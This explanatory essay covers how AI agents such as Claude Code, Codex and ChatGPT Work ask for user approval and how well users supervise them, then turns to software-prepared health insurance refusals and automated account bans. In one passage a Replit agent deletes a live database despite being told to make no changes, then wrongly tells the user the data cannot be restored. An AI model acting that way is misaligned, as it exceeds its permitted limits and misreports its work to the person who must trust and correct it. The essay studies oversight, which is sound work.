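### What three products ask about

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general tasks, has replaced the older ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists as no longer available. The table summarises the three current agents' settings from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. These settings change often.

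| Product and setting | Runs without asking | Asks the user about | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network use | Anything the user has put under a deny rule |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Most edits in the project folder, and other actions that a second model passes | Actions the user has put under an ask rule | Actions that the second model rejects, such as most releases to a live system, and anything under a deny rule |
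| Codex, standard preset | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder | Edits elsewhere, and network use | Nothing outright, unless the user or an administrator adds limits |
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Browsing and filling in forms on permitted sites | New websites, bookings, payments and other commitments | Sites the user has blocked, and some restricted actions |

The three companies' products ask for approval at different points. Codex asks mostly when it needs to go outside its sandbox, in which the computer's operating system limits the files and network connections a program can reach. ChatGPT Work asks based on an action's consequences, so permission to visit a travel site doesn't include permission to book. Mistral, a French AI company, has a simpler rule. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, its agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts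 or deletes anything in an external system.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, checks whether actions go beyond the user's request or touch systems not known to be trustworthy. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Until then, the AI decides which actions to take instead of preparing them for the user to approve. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

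Claude Code's default has changed quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents and their safety features, recorded it as read-only by default, with explicit approval required for edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to switch auto mode on when it was announced. It is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though not for Enterprise customers. New users on those plans see one notice about it and may never deliberately choose to give up approving commands.

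Users can also give an agent more permission, often from within the approval request. In manual mode, a prompt to approve a command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Codex users can turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, or turn off both with a setting that OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices for connected apps such as email, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". An approval card may also offer "Always allow", except to members of an employer-managed workspace or for actions that need extra safety review.

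Companies can build shared agents in ChatGPT. By default, these agents need human approval for actions that change data, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. But the person who builds an agent can set these actions to "Never ask", and that setting then applies to everyone who uses the agent.

A product can also start preparing actions it once refused. OpenAI trained Operator, ChatGPT agent's predecessor, to refuse banking transactions and decisions on job applications (OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*). ChatGPT now offers some financial actions through connected accounts to adults with a US account (OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*).

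### How approval changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could see only single actions by those other agents, not whole tasks, so the findings about experience come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time.

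The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

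Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval. Experienced users "tend to stop reviewing each action", in Anthropic's words, and step in when something goes wrong. The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic therefore urges policymakers to make sure people can intervene, rather than impose rigid controls, according to the summary in *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026).

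On this interpretation, experienced users no longer review every action and step in only when something seems wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The same figures are also consistent with people mostly no longer checking, because longer turns alone could produce the rise in interruptions. If a user stops one action in every 100, she interrupts about 5% of turns that contain five actions and about 11% of turns that contain twelve. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that turns typically contain five actions for novices and twelve for experts. The study defines expertise as knowledge of the task rather than the number of past sessions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, interruptions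 per turn could double without anyone paying more attention to each action.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably left by then. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users adjusting that setting to a preference they already had.

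Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. As with a recruiter who rarely disagrees with the AI, that rate alone doesn't show whether users check what they approve. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone who uses ChatGPT to update a list of software tasks complains that it asks for approval every time, and says he always gives it. His request for fewer prompts is reasonable since the updates are low-risk, and a prompt he always accepts does little to protect him.

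The follow-up study modestly supports the favourable reading. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, against 4% of those with novices. People who know the subject seem better at getting an agent back on course. However, the expertise ratings came from a model and depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent, so expertise and success weren't measured independently.

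Neither study's figures show what share of the agent's mistakes users caught, which is the number needed to judge how well they supervised it. A company could estimate that share by planting harmless faults in a practice project, much as a refund desk can mix requests with known answers into its reviewers' queue. Without that measurement, the rise in automatic approval is better evidence that users trust the agent than that they supervise it well.

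### A request the user can check

The landlord can easily check the plumber's $480 payment because the request names the recipient and the amount. If it said only "Complete the payment?", she would make the same click with nothing to compare with the invoice. For an email, she needs to see the full address, the text and any attachments, since sending a correct message to the wrong Harris can do as much damage as sending a wrong message.

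Claude Code applies a similar rule to deletions. A command can refer to a folder by a stand-in name that is replaced with the real one only when the command runs. In auto mode, the classifier blocks a forced deletion that uses such a name if it can't determine which folder the name refers to. It lifts the block once the user or the agent gives the exact path.

Even when a user specifies an exact command, its text may not show everything it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approval for coding agents, describes a test in which the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In another test, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The user had requested both exact commands, and Claude Code's auto mode let them proceed. The paper's own system first ran each command in a sandbox, and the changes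 it reported were enough to block the command. The agent then completed each task safely, in the second case by backing up the database and running only the update.

The two cases show that such effects can be missed, but they don't show how often this happens. Showing the approver a report of the effects looks practical. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words, which a person could read before approving. The full record of what the command did was about 70 times as long. A bank transfer can't be tried in a sandbox first, so a payment request has to include all the detail itself.

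The number of approval requests matters as much as their content. In Anthropic's follow-up study, a typical session had about four turns of around ten actions each. If the agent asked before all 40 actions, a user who spent ten seconds on each request would lose almost seven minutes and probably stop reading the requests well before the end. Many of those actions only read files, and a product can allow them without asking.

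An agent can also ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. People in that study made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they are better placed to judge a plan than the steps. Claude Code has a mode that blocks edits until the user accepts a plan. However, the user has to approve the plan before seeing its effects. If the user also chooses to continue in auto mode, most of the edits and commands that follow don't need a person's approval.

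Fewer approval requests are needed where mistakes are easy to undo. Codex recommends its standard preset only in folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and suggests read-only access elsewhere. Version control can't restore changes that were never saved to it, so Claude Code's classifier blocks several commands that would discard them. An agent can also leave an email in the drafts folder, or schedule the plumber's payment for the next morning so the landlord has an evening to cancel it.

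An approval should also lapse when the action changes. If the bank adds a $15 fee after the landlord has approved $480, the agent should ask again, especially if the account number changes too. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar for network connections: it reuses the classifier's permission for a destination until new content enters the conversation, then checks again. "Always allow" removes this protection, so it suits updates to a task list much better than payments.

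Finally, a log should record what the user saw, what she approved and what happened afterwards, because these can differ. OpenAI cautions that an approval or a message from ChatGPT doesn't by itself establish that a financial provider completed a transaction, so the landlord should be able to find the bank's confirmation next to her approval. Logs can also contain less than managers expect. For ChatGPT agent, the records that companies could export for compliance included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so an auditor could read what an employee had asked for but couldn't see what the agent clicked.

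### Limits outside the prompt

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the online coding service Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin said the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the databases its agents use during development from the live ones.

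Lemkin's instruction was clear, and a clearer one might not have helped, because a model usually follows the instructions in its prompt but doesn't always. Permissions are enforced by other software, so an agent without the password to the live database can't delete it, even if it disregards the instruction. Replit's repair relied on permissions.

An instruction can also drop out of the conversation. When a Claude Code user writes "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't send its changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction may be lost if the software has shortened a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

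*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations. A company that writes its standards into the agent's standing instructions file has "documented an intention", while one that puts them into centrally managed settings has "deployed a control". OpenAI uses such controls for its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a Codex configuration that requires the sandbox, allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

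Limits set outside the agent don't prevent mistakes within the range they allow. The builder of a shared ChatGPT agent can restrict its emails to addresses at one company (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*), but the agent can still write to the wrong person there. A sandbox around the project folder wouldn't have saved the source file in the deployment test, because the file was inside the project. These limits work best against the few actions that would be disastrous, such as deleting a live database, and approval requests can deal with mistakes that depend on context.

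### When the action affects someone else

When the landlord makes a mistake with the plumber, she bears the loss herself. Suppose she then asks the agent to answer 40 applications for a flat, and it drafts one acceptance and 39 refusals. It has misread one applicant's monthly income as annual income. The landlord approves all 40 replies, and since she has found a tenant, she has no particular reason to look for the error.

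Every safeguard in the product serves the landlord, who can see the drafts, cancel a message before it goes out, and read the log. The refused applicant can do none of this and may not know that an agent was involved. Patients are in the same position when a doctor signs a batch of insurance refusals that software has prepared. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits automated housing decisions without human involvement, but such a rule doesn't give the applicant a way to reach the person involved.

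The applicant therefore needs her own way to challenge the refusal. As with a refused refund, the message should state the key fact, here her income, and say how to appeal. If she appeals, the landlord should check the original application before signing a lease with another tenant, because after that the landlord can no longer correct a mistake by offering her the flat.

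## Health insurance refusals prepared for a doctor's signature

Some US health insurers have used software to prepare refusals to pay for medical care, which company doctors then signed. The process is similar to a landlord approving 39 drafted refusals unread, but on a far larger scale.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this review for some routine tests. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") used a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each one necessary. When a doctor sent a bill after treating a patient, software compared the codes on the bill with this list and prepared a refusal if they didn't match. Cigna's doctors signed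 these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

According to internal records, the medical directors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

PxDx also made it worthwhile to refuse small claims, so patients lost the protection that the high cost of review had given them. Former executives said that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, and Alan Muney, whose team developed PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills than to review them. In 2014 the company considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would produce more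 than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

Cigna (2023) responded that July to what it called "media misrepresentations". It says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims the system checks, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care, because the check happens after treatment. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that PxDx "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning".

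Matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm, and a patient with an unpaid bill has little reason to care whether it counts as AI. The other points matter more, because they suggest that PxDx did less harm than 300,000 refusals of care would have. But they don't explain why doctors spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further.

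### What the doctor's signature left out

PxDx refusals appeared to be reviewed by a person, because the software only prepared them and a licensed doctor had to sign each one before it took effect. A doctor who doubted a refusal could presumably have declined to sign it.

However, she had no basis for doubt, so in practice the list determined the result and the signature only added a doctor's name to it. A reviewer needs information and time as well as authority. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender, and nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

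The best defence of PxDx is that doctors had already used their judgement when they wrote the list. Cigna's published coverage policies cover a vitamin D test for more than 200 diagnosis codes. If the codes on a bill contain every relevant fact, a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer, only more slowly.

Codes can leave out relevant facts. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A proper review requires opening the file, but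 that isn't enough, since the second Cigna doctor considered van Terheyden's records and still got it wrong.

In 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento let part of a proposed class action over PxDx proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). By August 2026 the two sides had exchanged most of their documents and questioned several witnesses. They asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. The court had already set a trial date of 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

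### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that the company says plays no part in refusals. It uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. It also predicts how much therapy the patient will receive and where she will go afterwards. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses the software for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

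In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse further care. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. These depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents say they do.

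This narrows the case to whether physicians really made the refusals. In principle, the patients could win without proving that any of them needed more care, and UnitedHealth could win even if the refusals were medically wrong.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out the company's defence. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve a stay, but only about 122 physicians may refuse one. Coordinators refer a case to a physician when they can't tell whether the stay is necessary. The company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. It acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review, though they remain responsible for the schedule.

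A prediction can affect refusals through the timing of reviews, even if no physician sees it. Suppose each review carries a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal. A patient who has two reviews during her stay would then have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, and with five reviews the chance would be about 23%. A tool that leads coordinators to schedule more reviews could therefore increase refusals without recommending any.

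To test whether physicians follow the discharge dates that nH Predict gives, it would be better to hide the prediction from some of them, as suggested for lenders, than to check whether refusals cluster around those dates. If coordinators schedule reviews around the predicted dates, refusals will cluster there whether or not the physicians follow the prediction.

The plaintiffs' most striking evidence is a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth's staff and software arrived together in July 2019, so new reviewers with stricter instructions could have caused the increase as easily as the software's predictions.

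The same order, from March 2026, may help distinguish between these explanations. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from 2017 onwards about how nH Predict works, whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and physicians, which could reveal whether they were under pressure to follow the predictions. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

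In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that members overpaid, because their premiums paid for a review process they never received. On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026)). Georgetown Law's list of the case's major filings up to 18 September includes no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts or whether the plaintiffs can represent other members.

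### 3.6 million refusals without an appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment in advance for it to be covered. They received nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. They refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7%, up from 6.4% in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all prior authorisation, whether or not an insurer used AI.

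An appeal rate of 11.5% means about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded and 90,000 failed. The other refusals, about 3.6 million, were never appealed. Some of the patients in these cases may have received the treatment after their doctor sent a new request, and others may have paid for it themselves or gone without.

Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million refusals were wrong. The table shows how much difference that number makes, assuming every appeal was decided correctly.

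| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrongful refusals, including the 380,000 reversed | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 740,000 | 18% |
| 30% | 1.5 million | 36% |
| 80.7%, as on appeal | 3.3 million | 81% |

Most refusals were wrong only if more than about 46% of the unappealed ones were. The appeal figures can't show whether that is so.

### Why appealed refusals may differ from the rest

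As at the refund desk, people with strong cases probably appeal more often, which raises the overturn rate. In prior authorisation, the rate also includes refusals that were reasonable given the information the insurer had. Suppose a doctor requests a knee scan but forgets to mention that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The insurer refuses, then approves the scan when the doctor appeals with the missing information. Partial successes count as overturned too. If an insurer allows 10 of 20 requested therapy sessions and raises this to 12 on appeal, the patient is still eight sessions short.

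The high rate is still a warning, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than the one KFF drew from an earlier analysis. KFF found that 82% of appeals succeeded and wrote that this "raises questions" about whether insurers should have approved more requests at the start (Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023)).

The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF, but the overturn rate in 2024 was similar to that in previous years, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). If only the strongest cases reached appeal, the overturn rate should have fallen as more people appealed. The extra appeals were apparently not much weaker than the earlier ones, so many good cases probably remain among the refusals that nobody appeals. Other things may also have changed over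 those years, and these figures don't show how many such cases there are.

In a 2023 letter to Cigna, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If Cigna's commercial plans were similar, she wrote, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover (ProPublica). Her inference applies figures for requests made before treatment to bills sent after it. It also applies the results of people who appealed to people who didn't. She had better grounds for asking Cigna how many PxDx refusals were appealed and how many were reversed.

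Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have gone unappealed. Some doctors would have resubmitted the claim with another code instead, and patients who never received a bill would have had no reason to appeal.

### A random audit of unappealed refusals

An audit could replace the guesses in the table with an estimate. Suppose independent doctors examine 1,000 unappealed refusals, picked at random from the 3.6 million, and find 300 of them wrong. The true share would then probably be between 27% and 33%, or 1.0 to 1.2 million wrongly refused requests that nobody appealed. At half an hour per file, the audit would take 500 hours. That is five times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 PxDx refusals, but little time for an industry that handles 53 million requests a year.

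The doctors should judge each request without knowing what the insurer decided, and the sample should include some approved requests so that they can't guess. They should also come from outside the insurer. In van Terheyden's case, the company's own doctor upheld the refusal and an outside doctor reversed it.

A refusal can be right given the documents the insurer had but wrong given the patient's full records. If 100 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong on the insurer's documents and 300 were wrong on the full records, most of the errors came from missing paperwork. The insurer could prevent many of these errors by asking for the missing document before it refuses. An overturn rate doesn't separate them from refusals that were wrong on the documents the insurer already had.

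A national sample of 1,000 would also hide differences between insurers and between treatments, so each insurer needs its own sample. Auditing a few dozen files every month would serve patients better than one large audit a year, because an insurer can still approve a scan a month late but can't give back a nursing facility stay that ended last spring. When the auditors find a wrongful refusal, the insurer should reopen that case and look for others like it.

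### Approve-only automation in health insurance

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids the health insurers that the state regulates from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that determination, after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so in effect these insurers can automate a medical decision only to approve care.

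Cigna describes PxDx as approve-only too, with software paying 94% of claims and medical directors reviewing the rest. ProPublica's account differs only in what that review consisted of, but whether the design protects anyone depends on the review. The most important part of SB 1120 is therefore the requirement to consider individual circumstances. A law that required only a doctor's decision might have accepted 50 refusals signed in ten seconds, but a doctor can't consider 50 clinical histories in that time.

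In June 2025 all the major Medicare Advantage insurers also voluntarily pledged to make prior authorisation easier, mainly through technology, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. Their trade association, AHIP, set a 2027 target of giving at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time when the request includes all the necessary documents. It also said that medical professionals would continue to review every request that insurers decline to approve on clinical grounds.

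The federal government is trying a related design in traditional Medicare, which it runs itself and which rarely requires prior authorisation. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. Each company earns a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for measures of quality, so the clinician's employer has a financial incentive to recommend more refusals.

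Savings alone can't show whether WISeR works, since wrongful refusals also save money. Becker's article *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* suggests Medicare Advantage as a possible reference point while the government assesses the pilot, but comparing refusal rates directly would be misleading. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of prior authorisation requests in 2024, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage, but this amounted to fewer than 150,000 refusals because only a limited set of services needed approval. A pilot that covers services the government already suspects of waste could have a high refusal rate even if every refusal were correct. An audit of the pilot's refusals and approvals would be more informative.

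### Wrongful approvals, delays and hurried doctors

Letting software approve requests but not refuse them does not stop it from approving too much. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 49 million requests in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, that would be about 490,000 cases, more than all the refusals reversed on appeal. Most would only waste money, but an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. Muney said Cigna designed PxDx partly to prevent harmful care.

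Doctors can also learn what the software approves. Cigna tells them in its refusal letters that they can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically. This lets doctors fix coding mistakes quickly, but it also shows a dishonest doctor how to get paid for an unnecessary test. The insurer should therefore audit a random sample of approvals too.

Patients whose requests the software doesn't approve at once have to wait. They are likely to have rare conditions or incomplete records, and some are very ill. An average can hide their delays. If an insurer approves 80% of requests within a minute and the other 20% wait ten days, the median wait is no more than a minute. The target in the insurers' pledge counts only approvals, so insurers could meet it while everyone else waits as long as before. Insurers should publish separate waiting times for requests that go to a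 person. Automatic approvals could shorten those waits by freeing doctors for the difficult cases, but only if the insurer doesn't reduce its staff by the same amount.

The doctors who handle these cases also know that the software declined to approve them. That suggests a refusal even if the screen shows no recommendation, just as a place outside a recruiter's top 50 suggests a rejection. The insurer can use the same remedies as for recruiters and refund staff, such as mixing in requests that the software would have approved and planting cases with known answers. It should also record whether the doctor opened the file.

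If a doctor spent ten minutes properly reviewing each of the 4.1 million refusals in Medicare Advantage, the work would take about 680,000 hours a year, or roughly 380 full-time doctors across the industry. The real number would be higher, because doctors would also have to read the requests they ended up approving. That still seems affordable for decisions about surgery or nursing care.

Manual review is harder to justify for a $350 blood test. Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 PxDx refusals would have taken 50,000 hours instead of 100, and Muney objected that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. But an insurer can avoid both manual review and batch signatures by paying small claims without review, as Cigna used to. It could also let the software refuse a claim, tell the patient that no doctor has looked at it, and make it easy to appeal. That would be more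 honest than signing an unread file, although California's SB 1120 prohibits it.

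## Account bans decided automatically, and their appeals

Online services close millions of accounts a year, and software can do this without human approval. Approve-only automation, which leaves decisions against users to employees, works poorly for bans because an abusive account would stay open until an employee got to it. Services therefore often ban first and rely on appeals to correct mistakes, so wrongly banned users depend on how well the appeal process works.

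### From detection to outcome

Suppose a potter sells her work through a photo-sharing site, where she has 8,000 followers. Software checks what she posts, and other users can report her. The software can detect known illegal pictures by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each image. If the hash of an upload matches that of a known illegal picture, the two are almost certainly the same, but the match doesn't show who uploaded it. For new material the site needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Anthropic uses both methods, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and it runs several classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models, during conversations.

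The site then has to set a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, and 10,000 of them break a serious rule. The table shows two possible thresholds, with invented numbers.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers banned | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Innocent users banned | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of bans that are wrong | 53% | 12% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. Because innocent users outnumber rule-breakers by 999 to one, more than half of the bans are wrong. At the higher threshold, most bans are correct, but 3,000 rule-breakers stay on the site.

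A site can take milder action than a ban, such as removing one post, switching off some features or suspending the account for a week. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can permanently ban an account for repeated violations or for a single very serious one, such as posting child sexual exploitation, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Repeated violations add strikes that expire after a year, and Meta disables the account when it reaches a set number.

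After the ban, the site sends the potter a notice. A useful notice states which post broke which rule and how to appeal. If she learns only that she violated "community standards", she doesn't know what to deny. Her appeal then goes to a person or back to software, and the site either restores the account or makes the ban final.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares this with the previous half-year, for which the company published totals in January (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are based on the company's rounded numbers.

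| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Overturned bans may have risen faster because Anthropic's detection became less accurate, or because its reviewers became more willing to reverse a ban or had more time to find mistakes.

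A single fault could also have produced the whole increase. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly banned 30,000 people, who all appealed and got their accounts back. Without those appeals, Anthropic would have overturned 12,000 bans from 368,000 appeals, or 3.3%, the same rate as before. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is correct.

The 10.6% also differs from an overturn rate because Anthropic counts appeals received, not appeals decided. The company says on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email (Anthropic). If 100,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, for example, the 42,000 reversals would be 14% of decided appeals. Some of the reversals may also concern bans from 2025.

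Anthropic's page doesn't include the share of bans that software made by itself, or whether people decide the appeals. The company says that classifiers power its systems for "detection and enforcement", which suggests a large automated share. So does the volume of about 63,000 bans a day. Checking each for one minute would have taken 190,000 hours, or the work of roughly 210 full-time employees for the half-year.

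Checking only the appeals would take much less staff time. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of about 74 full-time employees. The help page says that the company's Safeguards team "can further investigate" a ban after an appeal, which doesn't guarantee that a person reads every one.

The page also doesn't break the bans down by reason. The reasons listed on the help page include repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported country, and breaking the terms of service. People banned for different reasons probably appeal at very different rates. A reseller who opened 500 accounts has little reason to contest each ban, while someone who lost two years of work conversations has good reason to appeal. A 3.5% appeal rate is worrying if many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to ordinary users who gave up, but not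 if most belonged to people like the reseller.

As with insurance refusals, only reviewing a random sample could show how many of the 11 million or so unappealed bans were wrong. If 1% were, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 110,000 accounts, more than twice as many as it reinstated. The company's more detailed EU reports can't provide the missing figure, because they cover only some features of Claude.ai and so far end in December 2025.

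### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta created and funds it, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes. In June 2026 the Board published its first ruling on a permanent ban, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board found that the posts were credible threats and upheld the ban.

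Meta's internal experts, not software, made this decision. The account was close to the number of strikes that leads to an automatic ban but hadn't reached it. The experts reviewed it only because the journalist knew people who worked at Meta and complained to them. After the first complaint, Meta removed one abusive post but missed the two threats. It found them on a second review and banned the account. The Board noted that a target without such connections would have had no recourse.

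Meta's milder penalties had also achieved little. It had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Instagram offers live broadcasting only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and this user's threats were in ordinary posts. Facebook can suspend an account for increasingly long periods, but Instagram has no such step between blocking live video and disabling the account. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set time, so that its owner could see it but not post.

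Meta's rules were hard to follow. On one page, Meta said that a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and on another it said ten strikes.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, most of them from people who had lost accounts. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban, or that Meta never gave a reason. These comments can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write and the Board didn't investigate their cases. They are better evidence about the process, since so many people describe the same missing reasons and failed appeals.

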